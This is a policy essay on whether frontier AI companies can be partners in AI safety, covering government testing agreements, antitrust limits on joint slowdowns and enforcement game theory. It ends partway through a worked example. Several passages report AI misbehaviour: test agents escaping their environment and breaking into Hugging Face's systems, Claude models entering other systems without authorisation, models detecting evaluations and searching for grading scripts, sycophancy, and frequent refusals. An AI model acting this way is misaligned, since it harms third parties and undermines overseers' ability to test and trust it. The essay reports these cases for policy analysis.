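# Can large AI companies be partners in AI safety? Public-private partnership, regulatory capture and accountability

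## What partnership with AI companies means

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or loss of human control. Much of that work now depends on a few frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Government agencies test these companies' models under voluntary agreements, nonprofit groups examine them with access that the companies grant, and company staff help write voluntary standards. All of this is called partnership, but the term can describe anything from two research teams working on the same problem to a firm paying for its own inspection. A company may deserve to be called a partner in one of these settings and not in another.

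### The parties and what each one holds

Frontier developers hold the models, which matters most before release, when nobody else can examine a model without its developer's permission. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The word "could" is deliberate, because many of the precautions the paper proposes apply before anyone knows what a model can do. Someone therefore has to examine the model early, while the developer still controls access to it.

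Developers also have the compute (the specialised chips and data centres that training requires) and most of the people who know how to use it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) listed chips, talent, data and energy as the inputs to a frontier model and judged that a few large companies hold almost all of them. An overseer therefore faces an information asymmetry, because the company knows things about its models and conduct that the overseer does not.

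Governments have legal authority, but the officials who deal with the companies day to day mostly cannot use it. In the United States, the main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name on 3 June 2025. Oduro (2025) noted in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* that the mission changed too: the institute had set out to advance the science of AI safety with academia and civil society, while CAISI became industry's main point of contact in government. By October 2026 the unit had been renamed again. Its official NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators as the basis of its work.

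CAISI's British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also tests models and does research. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget.

Only a legislature can make it a legal duty for AI companies to grant requests for access. Legislatures tend to lack the technical knowledge to write such a duty well, and sometimes they lack the will to write it at all. For *A Dynamic Governance Model for AI*, Carvão, Atir and Ancheva (2025) interviewed 49 technology executives, policymakers and congressional staff, who agreed that the existing system of governance was inadequate but agreed on little else. The paper concludes that Congress lacked the political will and urgency to act.

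Nonprofit evaluators such as METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do by themselves, neither control the models nor have legal authority, but they can offer independence. They don't sell competing products or answer to a government minister, and they lose nothing if a launch is delayed. Their independence depends on the terms of their access, though, because an evaluator that relies on a company's goodwill could lose access by displeasing the company.

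### What counts as a partnership

A partnership in AI safety is an arrangement in which a company and a public body or independent group pursue a safety aim by agreement, and each supplies something the other lacks. Both sides must have been free to refuse and must still be free to leave. The aim must be safety, even if the company also hopes for good publicity or the public body for a bigger budget. People often use the word "partnership" for four arrangements that fail at least one of these conditions.

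Self-regulation is the arrangement closest to partnership, but under it the company, or the industry as a body, writes the rules and checks its own compliance, and no outsider has to be involved. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is closer to self-regulation than the president's involvement suggests. It creates no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine reported, and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and head of the president's AI task force, may also allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force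 a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argued that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust will also require collaboration with the government and others.

Unlike ordinary regulation, partnership requires a company's consent. AP draws a comparison with cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests vehicles with dummies inside, publishes the results and sets national standards, all without needing carmakers' agreement. Regulators and companies may still cooperate under such a system, but companies keep their legal duties even if the cooperation ends, which would end a partnership. Government can also test products without either consent or a rule. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, covertly tested four public AI products in spring 2026, according to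 MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). This method works only on products already on the market, so outsiders need either permission or a law to examine a model earlier.

When a government buys AI systems for its own use, it deals with the company as a customer. Safety may be a term of the contract, and a large buyer can insist on strict terms, but the contract's purpose is to supply the product. In practice, the roles of customer and safety partner overlap. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, described the White House and AI companies working on unpublished safety measures while the companies were also pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts. An agency that relies on a company's model has its own reason to hope that the model does well in safety tests.

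State ownership leaves no second party to reach an agreement with, because a government that owns the developer can give it orders. Belfield thinks nationalisation is very unlikely in the United States. Buying the leading companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, expropriating them would meet strong legal and political opposition, and the federal government has had little interest in, or experience of, large nationalisations for decades.

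### Research and oversight

Partnerships that meet the definition come in two kinds, and the difference between them matters more than the distinctions above. In a research partnership, both sides want to learn something, such as how to measure whether a model can help with a cyberattack. In an oversight partnership, one side judges the other, and its judgment may affect whether a product goes on sale.

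The same agreement often has an agency both evaluate a company's models and advise the company on safety. CAISI's official purpose is to facilitate testing and collaborative research. In 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST said at the time that the institute planned to evaluate the companies' models and work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on making the models safer.

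The main difference between joint research and safety testing is who bears the consequences of a bad result. When a joint experiment fails, both teams still learn something, and other scientists can try to repeat it. A bad safety test may lose the company months of sales, and the company controls much of the evidence the test relies on. A developer with excellent safety researchers can therefore be a first-rate research partner and still be the wrong party to decide what an evaluator may publish about it. Similarly, a company with little safety research to contribute may be a good subject of inspection if it gives inspectors what they ask for. Doing good safety science is weak evidence of how a company will behave under scrutiny, and arguments about "working with the labs" tend to conflate the two.

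### The strongest form: a joint programme to build frontier AI

Most partnerships are modest, such as lending a model or co-writing a paper. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed a much larger one, in which the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies would build frontier AI together. The allies would include Britain, some European Union and NATO countries, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. The companies he named include Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the chip firms Nvidia, ASML and TSMC.

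People often call such a scheme a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. Belfield thinks the comparison is misleading because CERN's research has little military use, so it can include rivals. He prefers to compare the scheme to the F-35 fighter programme, in which a lead contractor and many subcontractors work for a group of allied governments under American leadership, and each ally's access depends on what it contributes. He adds that the F-35 programme is notorious for running late and over budget.

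The plan has five phases:

1. The governments agree on a pilot, choose private partners and commit in advance to buying the next generation of AI chips.
2. The project builds a computing cluster and trains a frontier model, with risk assessments and tests before, during and after training.
3. If the pilot succeeds, the partners repeat it at a larger scale, deciding afresh every year or two whether to go on.
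4. The remaining private and national projects join. Nobody bans them from training frontier models alone, but chipmakers sell the most advanced chips to the joint project first, and perhaps eventually to it alone.
5. The project becomes a place where rival states such as China can verify what the West is doing, much as arms-control inspectors do. They do not become members.

Cost drives the argument. Writing in 2024, Belfield put a frontier training run at $10 million to $100 million and expected $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade if the trend held, with the cluster itself costing roughly ten times as much as the run. At that price, he reasoned, only the largest companies, a national government or an alliance could pay. He ranked these three options on seven properties, with 1 as the best:

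| Property | Private project | National project | US-led allied project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Free of racing between rivals | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These are Belfield's own judgments, which he presents as a contribution to a debate he does not claim to settle. The allied project ranks first on five properties but last on feasibility. The safety ranking also relies on the assumption that a joint project would have a clear lead and so be under less pressure to hurry.

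Consent is one of two points on which the programme may not fit the definition. Belfield expects the US government to make the main decisions, but allies and companies would be entitled to notice and consultation and could always withdraw. He wants companies to join willingly, partly because unwilling ones would sue, and he would let participants profit. By the fourth phase, however, a company that withdraws may be unable to buy the chips it needs to stay at the frontier. Its freedom to leave would then be mostly formal, and the arrangement would be much closer to regulation.

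Even a joint programme, the closest form of partnership in development, would need an overseer outside the partnership. The government would share the risk, and its money and prestige would depend on the model it is supposed to judge. Belfield accepts that the project would concentrate power, by reducing perhaps four frontier projects to perhaps one, and that it would need strong scrutiny from Congress and the courts. He also suggests that an international agency could oversee it.

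### Three test cases

Pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model before its release, fits the definition of partnership well when the tester is a government agency. The company provides the model, and the agency contributes public standing and knowledge that a private firm may lack, for example about weapons. Either can refuse to take part. This is a partnership in oversight, and it also involves some research if the agency advises on improvements. Whether it is a good partnership depends on matters the definition doesn't cover, such as how long the agency has to test the model and who learns the results.

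The White House Accord includes a promise that companies will pay their own auditors. Companies in many industries pay for their own inspections, so the fee alone does not rule out a partnership. It depends on who chooses the auditor, who sets the standard and who reads the report. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the external auditor under the Accord reports to a committee of the company's own board. If the company also picks the auditor and can replace it, the arrangement is self-regulation. It could become a partnership if a public body or an independent group set the terms. Carvão and colleagues propose something close to that, in which government, industry and civil society would write the evaluation standards together and independent firms would audit against them. The standards would include a way of grading the auditors, to guard against what they call "audit and process theater".

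Helping to draft a bill is the hardest of the cases. It resembles a partnership because the company has expertise, the legislature has authority, and both may sincerely want a safer industry. But a legislature should not make law by agreement with the people it will bind. The statute will also apply to competitors who never saw the draft, and it will still bind the company if it changes its mind. The company is an interested party giving advice, though that advice can be good. Anderljung and colleagues, a group of 24 that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, concluded that self-regulation was unlikely to suffice and that governments should consider licensing frontier models. They published the argument under their names and affiliations, so anyone could challenge it. The public has no such chance when a company supplies wording in private. Calling either activity a partnership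 would wrongly suggest that the company shares the legislature's authority to write the rules.

### From the 2023 commitments to December 2026

The present arrangements grew out of public, voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023. The government set up the US AI Safety Institute that autumn, and the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The institute, renamed CAISI after the change of administration, announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 (Digital Watch, *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*).

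In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools, when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its August 2026 technical report. METR, an outside organisation, later investigated. Anthropic later reported four cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without authorisation during tests, and Meta disclosed a testing incident of its own, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Google has had a similar incident. The Hugging Face case complicates the usual picture of information asymmetry, in which the company knows what the overseer does not, because OpenAI itself did not know for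 several days that its agents were probably responsible.

The US government responded by working through the companies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had still not published it in September. The Accord followed on 29 September and included language about models that hack into systems in unintended ways. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the task force under Clayton. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that it has no statutory authority. It has 120 days to produce recommendations, and by 16 October it had told the companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

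Meanwhile, CAISI was moving closer to the president. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would transfer to the White House. In November, two former officials told AP that the White House had asked CAISI's leaders to report to it informally. Critics worried that the agency's findings might be softened to suit the industry, while others thought it might gain influence and money.

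On 3 December, members of the task force met the Accord's signatories and set deadlines. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date, according to a White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

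## The argument for treating AI companies as partners

The argument for partnership is practical. Its supporters do not have to believe that AI companies are trustworthy, only that an overseer who works with them will prevent more harm than one who fights them. The argument has five premises:

1. The evidence needed to judge a frontier model is inside the company that built it.
2. Governments cannot yet obtain or interpret that evidence without the company's help.
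3. Much safety research needs unreleased models, a lot of compute and the company's own staff.
4. Companies have some interest of their own in safety.
5. Hostility makes companies disclose less.

Supporters conclude that cooperating with AI companies improves safety more than confronting them does. Some of the premises are stronger than others, and a sceptic can accept several of them and still reject the conclusion.

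### 1. The evidence is inside the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that if AI systems develop dangerous properties, they will probably do so during training, when only the developer has the model. Outsiders who wait for the release will test the model late, and may also test the wrong thing. A system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and on how much computing power it uses to work through a problem, so a test of the bare model can miss a lot. Some risks come from the developer's own practices, which outsiders can't discover by questioning a model. The paper's examples are how a developer handles its algorithmic secrets and whether it watches for insiders who might sabotage its safety systems.

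Much of the expertise in evaluating models is also inside the companies. Alignment evaluations test whether a model is inclined to act in harmful ways that its developers did not intend. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) wrote that companies such as Anthropic, their employer, do a significant fraction of this work internally and publish it late or never.

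Still, a sceptic can fairly say that a company's records are not the only source of evidence. Outsiders have learned a good deal without inside access, as the Government Accountability Office did in its covert tests and Hugging Face did when it noticed the July 2026 attack.

But these discoveries came after a release or an attack, and the outsiders saw only part of what had happened. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that about 1,200 agents had escaped their test environment and that roughly 95 percent of them were running an internal OpenAI research model. Hugging Face could see a break-in, but it could hardly have established either fact from its own side. This premise is hard to dispute when it comes to judging a model before release.

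### 2. Governments cannot yet manage alone

Lawmakers can easily misjudge the technology. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its ability to new training methods and to extra computing time spent on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. The threshold was a reasonable stand-in for dangerous capability, but the technology had outgrown it before the bill could take effect.

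The obvious objection is that the state can pass better laws and hire better people. Anderljung and colleagues list disclosure rules, monitoring and whistleblower protection as ways to let regulators see what developers are doing. Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies rather than models, with a trigger such as annual spending on AI research, so that it wouldn't go out of date whenever training methods changed. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier, and they think such a law should, at least for now, mainly help the public and policymakers understand the risks. Neither is hostile to the industry. Both worry about stifling innovation, and Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper.

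A disclosure law would deliver the documents, but the government would still need experts to understand them, and experts are expensive to hire. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a news report that Meta hired one researcher away from Apple with a pay package worth more than $200 million. That is more than twenty times CAISI's annual budget. Some experts will work in government for far less, and UK AISI's bigger budget suggests that the gap is partly a political choice.

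The premise is therefore true of the United States today, but Congress could make it false within a few years. Until then, an agency that relies on companies' help should use it to train its own staff, or it will need the same help indefinitely.

### 3. Safety research needs what companies have

A university team can study a released model but cannot easily study one in the middle of training or switch off the filters that surround a commercial product. Even a large company has blind spots, because designing a test involves so many choices that, as Bowman and colleagues put it, no single team can explore them all.

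Bowman and colleagues described the best-documented piece of joint research, in which Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's models in the summer of 2025. The companies published their results on the same day, 27 August. Each used the other's public API, the interface developers use to send requests to a model, and relaxed some of its own external safety filters so that the other could complete its tests.

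Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Its main tool was an auditing agent, a version of Claude that invents unusual situations and acts them out in long conversations with the model under test. Another Claude model then scored the transcripts, in nearly all cases without seeing which model had produced them. The misuse scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones.

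OpenAI's o3 generally did as well as or better than Anthropic's best models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with serious harm when their instructions encouraged it. The testers saw models help simulated users shop for nuclear materials on the dark web and plan attacks on sporting events, usually after a simple direct request. Every model except o3, including both Claude models, was sycophantic to some degree, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. In some conversations the models came to encourage what looked like delusions.

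The tests in the other direction, which OpenAI (2025) reported, covered Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4:

| Test | Result for the Claude models |
|---|---|
| Keeping to the developer's instructions when a user tries to override them | Strong, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safety training) | Weaker than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding false statements | Refused to answer as often as 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini refused less and made more false statements |
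| Avoiding scheming (covertly working against instructions) | Sonnet 4 among the best, with o3; Opus 4 did worse with its reasoning switched on |

OpenAI and Anthropic, though rivals, published unflattering findings about each other and themselves, which companies in most industries don't do. The practical effect is less clear. OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing research priorities, and it had released GPT-5 before the results came out, so the exercise could not have affected any decision to release the models it covered. The scores also don't support a ranking. One OpenAI test, for instance, used prompts that human testers had originally developed against OpenAI's own models.

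The gaps in the study support the premise better than its results do. Because both companies tested only public models, an independent laboratory could have done some of the work, but it would have run into the safety filters. Even Anthropic had to leave out every test that relies on reading a model's private reasoning. Felstead counts the restriction to released models as a shortfall of the exercise.

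Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, has worked with OpenAI on training models against deceptive behaviour, and its work shows why access to a model's private reasoning matters. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), by Apollo's head, reports that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Signs of this appeared at a rate of 1 to 2 percent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 percent in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Some models searched for the script that would grade them. Covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers suppressed this awareness and fell when they added it. A model that deceives less after training may therefore have become more honest or better at spotting tests, and an evaluator without access to its reasoning would struggle to tell which.

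Companies and public bodies also pay for research together. UK AISI funds alignment research jointly with outside partners. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members Felstead lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, runs an AI Safety Fund that supports independent research. Company money raises questions about independence, as industry funding of academics does in general. In March 2025 the Forum announced an agreement under which members share safety information, but Felstead found very few public details of how it works. The agreement may be doing a lot of good, but it is weak evidence that partnership works while outsiders can't examine it.

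### 4. Companies have some interest in safety

Accidents drive away customers and invite regulation, so even a company that cares only about profit has some reason to avoid them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and work on its next model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight. In an essay published on 12 September 2026, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down until safety research could catch up. He also committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

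A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. OpenAI's charter addresses this by promising to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. Felstead points out that the charter does not define such a project or say what counts as close. It gives only a "typical" trigger, which is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. He is more worried about this lack of criteria than about OpenAI changing its criteria later.

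Companies also differ, so a regulator who treats "the labs" as a single partner will trust some of them too much. One firm's restraint is no evidence about another's. Anthropic made its commitment on evaluators before any other company had agreed to match it. xAI does not appear among the Forum's members, although its owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Amodei's call.

Supporters reply that this problem arises when a company slows down alone. If the leading companies slowed down together, none would lose ground to the others, though all might lose ground to companies that did not join them. In the second step of Amodei's plan, companies in democratic countries would agree on checkpoints. A model that showed a given capability, such as breaking into software without help, would have to meet set safety conditions before its developer went further. Amodei accepted that some of this would need "government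 mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Competition law therefore partly determines how far companies can act on their interest in safety.

### Why competition law may deter safety agreements

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output as illegal in themselves, whatever the motive. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Competitors that agree to slow down are arguably limiting output. Holland & Knight's lawyers think a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court has classed as illegal in itself.

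Felstead works through four ways of pausing development after a model fails a safety test, which Alaga and Schuett had set out in 2023:

| Design | How it works | Antitrust risk, in Felstead's view |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Companies sign a contract to pause if any of their models fails | Considerable; a court may treat it as an illegal limit on output |
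| Mutual auditor | Each company signs separately with the same auditor and pauses when told that its own or a rival's model has failed | Unclear; objective tests would help the companies argue for the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None |

Most joint safety work carries much less antitrust risk than a pause. Felstead expects courts would probably uphold joint testing, the sharing of incident reports and joint work on models for safety testing, provided the companies don't also swap release dates or prices. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, likewise sees more room for collective safety work than the debate about waivers suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Fear of a lawsuit may still put companies off, because two federal agencies, the state attorneys general and private parties can all sue, and a company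 that wins still pays for its defence.

The companies disagree about how serious this is. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said Anthropic had proposed a limited waiver. Lehane thought none was necessary for the safety talks that the two companies had been holding with Google DeepMind for several weeks. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described a request for a broader exemption that would let AI companies pursue a coordinated slowdown. The talks show that the law hasn't stopped rivals from discussing safety, but not that it would allow them to slow down together.

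### What lawmakers and agencies could do

Official guidance is the lightest remedy. From 2000, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had guidelines on when competitors could work together, including "safety zones" for small collaborations, such as those with no more than 20 percent of a market. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. The comment period closed in May, and they had not issued a replacement when the newsletter aicentral later published *The “Safety” Cartel*. The old zones would have done little for frontier developers, since there are so few of them.

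A better model may be the agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which told companies that sharing technical information about threats was unlikely to break the law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, alluded to the statement in September 2026 and said any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". Guidance can persuade a court, but it doesn't bind judges or private plaintiffs.

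Congress could go further by extending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. Under that law, courts must judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government can limit their liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. The law excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products, so it probably wouldn't protect a joint pause. Felstead suggests a narrow exception for pauses that follow a specified safety trigger, as long as the process is transparent, has a time limit and is open to review.

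The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a second model. It exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats for security purposes. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a similar exemption for AI companies, covering loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. By mid-September 2026 the proposal was part of the annual defence bill, according to a Bloomberg report that Asianet Newsable relayed.

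The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) surveyed a panel of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a general exemption from antitrust law but would welcome guidance. The Chamber is a business lobby, and it didn't give the experts' names or a count of their answers, so the survey is at best a rough guide to opinion among competition lawyers. One respondent objected to any weighing of safety against competition, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had defended a ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure.

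An exemption limited to warnings about specific dangers looks like the best of these options, because it protects the most useful exchanges without covering the pace of development. For a joint slowdown, the legal requirement is the cleanest of Felstead's four designs, because it removes the antitrust problem and also binds companies that would never have joined voluntarily. This is awkward for the argument for partnership, since it makes regulation the best answer to the fear of losing ground.

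### 5. Hostility makes companies disclose less

In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reported the claim that this could harm paying subscribers. Stan (2026) noted in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint consists largely of the companies' public statements. It includes Amodei's written remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. After such a lawsuit, a cautious company lawyer might well advise executives to say less about safety.

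But the lawsuit shows only that candour can harm a company, not that any company has become less candid, and direct evidence of that is thin. Congress evidently believed in 2015 that fear of liability was holding back the sharing of information about cyber threats, but its belief doesn't establish how large the effect was. Felstead supports his claim of a deterrent effect on AI companies partly with Anthropic's own requests for clearer rules, and a company that wants legal protection has a reason to exaggerate how much it needs it.

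The events after the Hugging Face attack suggest the opposite, if anything. OpenAI was under intense scrutiny when it published a technical report on the incident. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed incidents of their own. They may have done so out of goodwill or because they expected to be found out, and the timing alone doesn't show which. Banking is a clearer case. Amodei compared his embedded evaluators to the federal supervisors who work inside large banks with broad access to data and staff. Those supervisors learn a great deal even though banks can't refuse them.

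Supporters of partnership can reply that companies under a legal duty to disclose have to hand over only what the law specifies. An inspector can demand a test report, but can't as easily demand an engineer's hunch that the test missed something, and a company that expects punishment may prefer that nobody writes the hunch down. This is plausible, and it suggests a narrower version of the premise. Punishing companies for what they report will probably make them report less, but punishing them for concealment may make them report more. A regulator who expects to deal with the same company for years can punish concealment without punishing the company for what it reports.

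### The case for treating companies as adversaries

Hanley and Rao (2026) state the opposing view in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*: "Big AI's call for an antitrust exemption is a ruse." People with very different politics share this suspicion. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman under Trump, said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies want rules that keep new competitors out. Lina Khan, who chaired the agency under Biden, responded to the same campaign by saying that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books". An expert on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel wanted binding rules in advance, on the grounds that the major developers' conduct had already shown that their incentives did not favor public safety.

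They have some historical support. Another of the Chamber's experts recalled a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". The newsletter aicentral describes the same danger in shared safety thresholds for AI: "The same mechanism that guards against dangerous models can also guard against competitive ones." Its main example is Project Glasswing, a consortium in which Anthropic and its partners use the company's Mythos model to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. The work is useful, but members also get access to a model that other companies can't use.

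These critics mostly object to companies gaining power over the market, and few object to joint research. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said that AI firms "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products", but also that the law already allows legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Even Hanley and Rao propose a way to structure safety talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington". Most of this criticism would apply to an industry-run slowdown but not to an exchange of tests like the one in 2025.

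The critics' best point is that overseers' access to AI companies need not depend on the companies' consent. Overseers must have access because they need inside evidence, expertise and unreleased models, but a law could grant it, as it does for bank supervisors. Where no such law exists, however, an overseer who refuses to deal with a company will not see its unreleased models.

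## When cooperation between regulator and company holds

Even without public spirit, a bank has reason to cooperate with its supervisor, because the supervisor will be back next year and can punish it. Researchers on regulation have worked out how much cooperation repeated supervision and the threat of punishment can explain. Their theory is useful for AI because an observer can check its conditions without deciding whether a company's executives mean well. The overseer must usually notice cheating and be willing to penalise it, and the company must care about what happens in later years.

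### Enforcement as a repeated game

Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, asked why many firms don't exploit lenient inspectors. Inspectors make fewer visits to firms they regard as good, overlook their trivial violations and give them time to fix serious ones. Scholz quoted a guess by Chester Bowles, a wartime price-control official, that about 20 percent of firms will obey any rule, 5 percent will never obey, and the other 75 percent will obey only if the government convincingly threatens to punish that 5 percent.

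Scholz treated enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. His example was a factory and a pollution agency:

| | Flexible agency | Strict agency |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | Costs the company $2 million; cuts pollution by 100 tons | Costs $4 million; cuts 125 tons |
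| Company evades | Costs $1 million; cuts 50 tons | Costs $3 million; cuts 75 tons |

The figures are illustrative, but two of the four outcomes come from cases Scholz investigated in California. In one district, a firm changed its production process with the agency's tacit consent. The change cut emissions more than the legally required scrubber would have, and cost much less. In another district, a firm fought the agency for years, then installed the smallest legal scrubber and ran it as inefficiently as it could.

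If the two sides meet only once, the company saves $1 million by evading and the agency gains 25 tons by being strict, whatever the other side does. They end up in the bottom right of the table, although both would prefer the top left.

Repeated meetings change this, because the agency can make its next move depend on the company's last one. In tit for tat, a player cooperates at first and then copies what the other player did in the previous round. An agency that plays this strategy is flexible with a company until the company evades, strict in the next round, and flexible again once the company complies. Whether the company complies depends on how much it values future rounds. Scholz measured this as a number between 0 and 1 by multiplying the ordinary financial discount factor by the company's estimate of the chance of another round. In the factory example, the company does better by complying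 if the number is above 0.5. Scholz put the typical industrial corporation at about 0.8, so all but the most hard-pressed firms would comply. If a company thinks the current round is the last, its number is 0 and it has no reason to comply.

The threshold depends heavily on how the agency treats firms that cooperate. In a second example it starts at 0.67. It falls to 0.23 if the agency lets cooperative firms meet its goals with methods that cut their costs by 10 percent. It rises to 0.92 if the agency gets better at monitoring cooperative firms but not evasive ones, because freedom from close supervision is part of the reward for cooperating. Voluntary access to AI companies has the same weakness, because only the companies that admit evaluators expose their faults to them. Unless a company loses something by refusing, letting evaluators in becomes less attractive as they become more thorough.

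### A worked example

In Scholz's basic model, the agency knows by the end of each round what the company did, but an AI regulator often won't. Even OpenAI took days to find out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. A simpler game, with invented numbers, shows how much detection matters.

A company earns 3 in each round in which it complies under a flexible regulator, and 5 in each round in which it evades. The regulator detects an evasion with probability q. Once it has detected one, it is strict for ever, and the company earns 1 a round. The company gives a payoff in the next round d times the weight of the same payoff now, where d has the same two ingredients as Scholz's number. Compliance pays under a condition that takes four steps to derive:

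1. By evading once, the company gains 5 − 3 = 2 immediately.
2. If the regulator catches it, the company loses 3 − 1 = 2 in every later round. Those losses are worth 2d + 2d² + 2d³ + … today, which adds up to 2d/(1 − d).
3. The regulator catches it only with probability q, so compliance pays if q × 2d/(1 − d) ≥ 2.
4. Rearranged, this is d ≥ (5 − 3)/[(5 − 3) + q(3 − 1)] = 1/(1 + q).

A company that plans to evade in every round until the regulator catches it faces the same condition.

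| Chance of detecting an evasion (q) | Lowest d at which compliance pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
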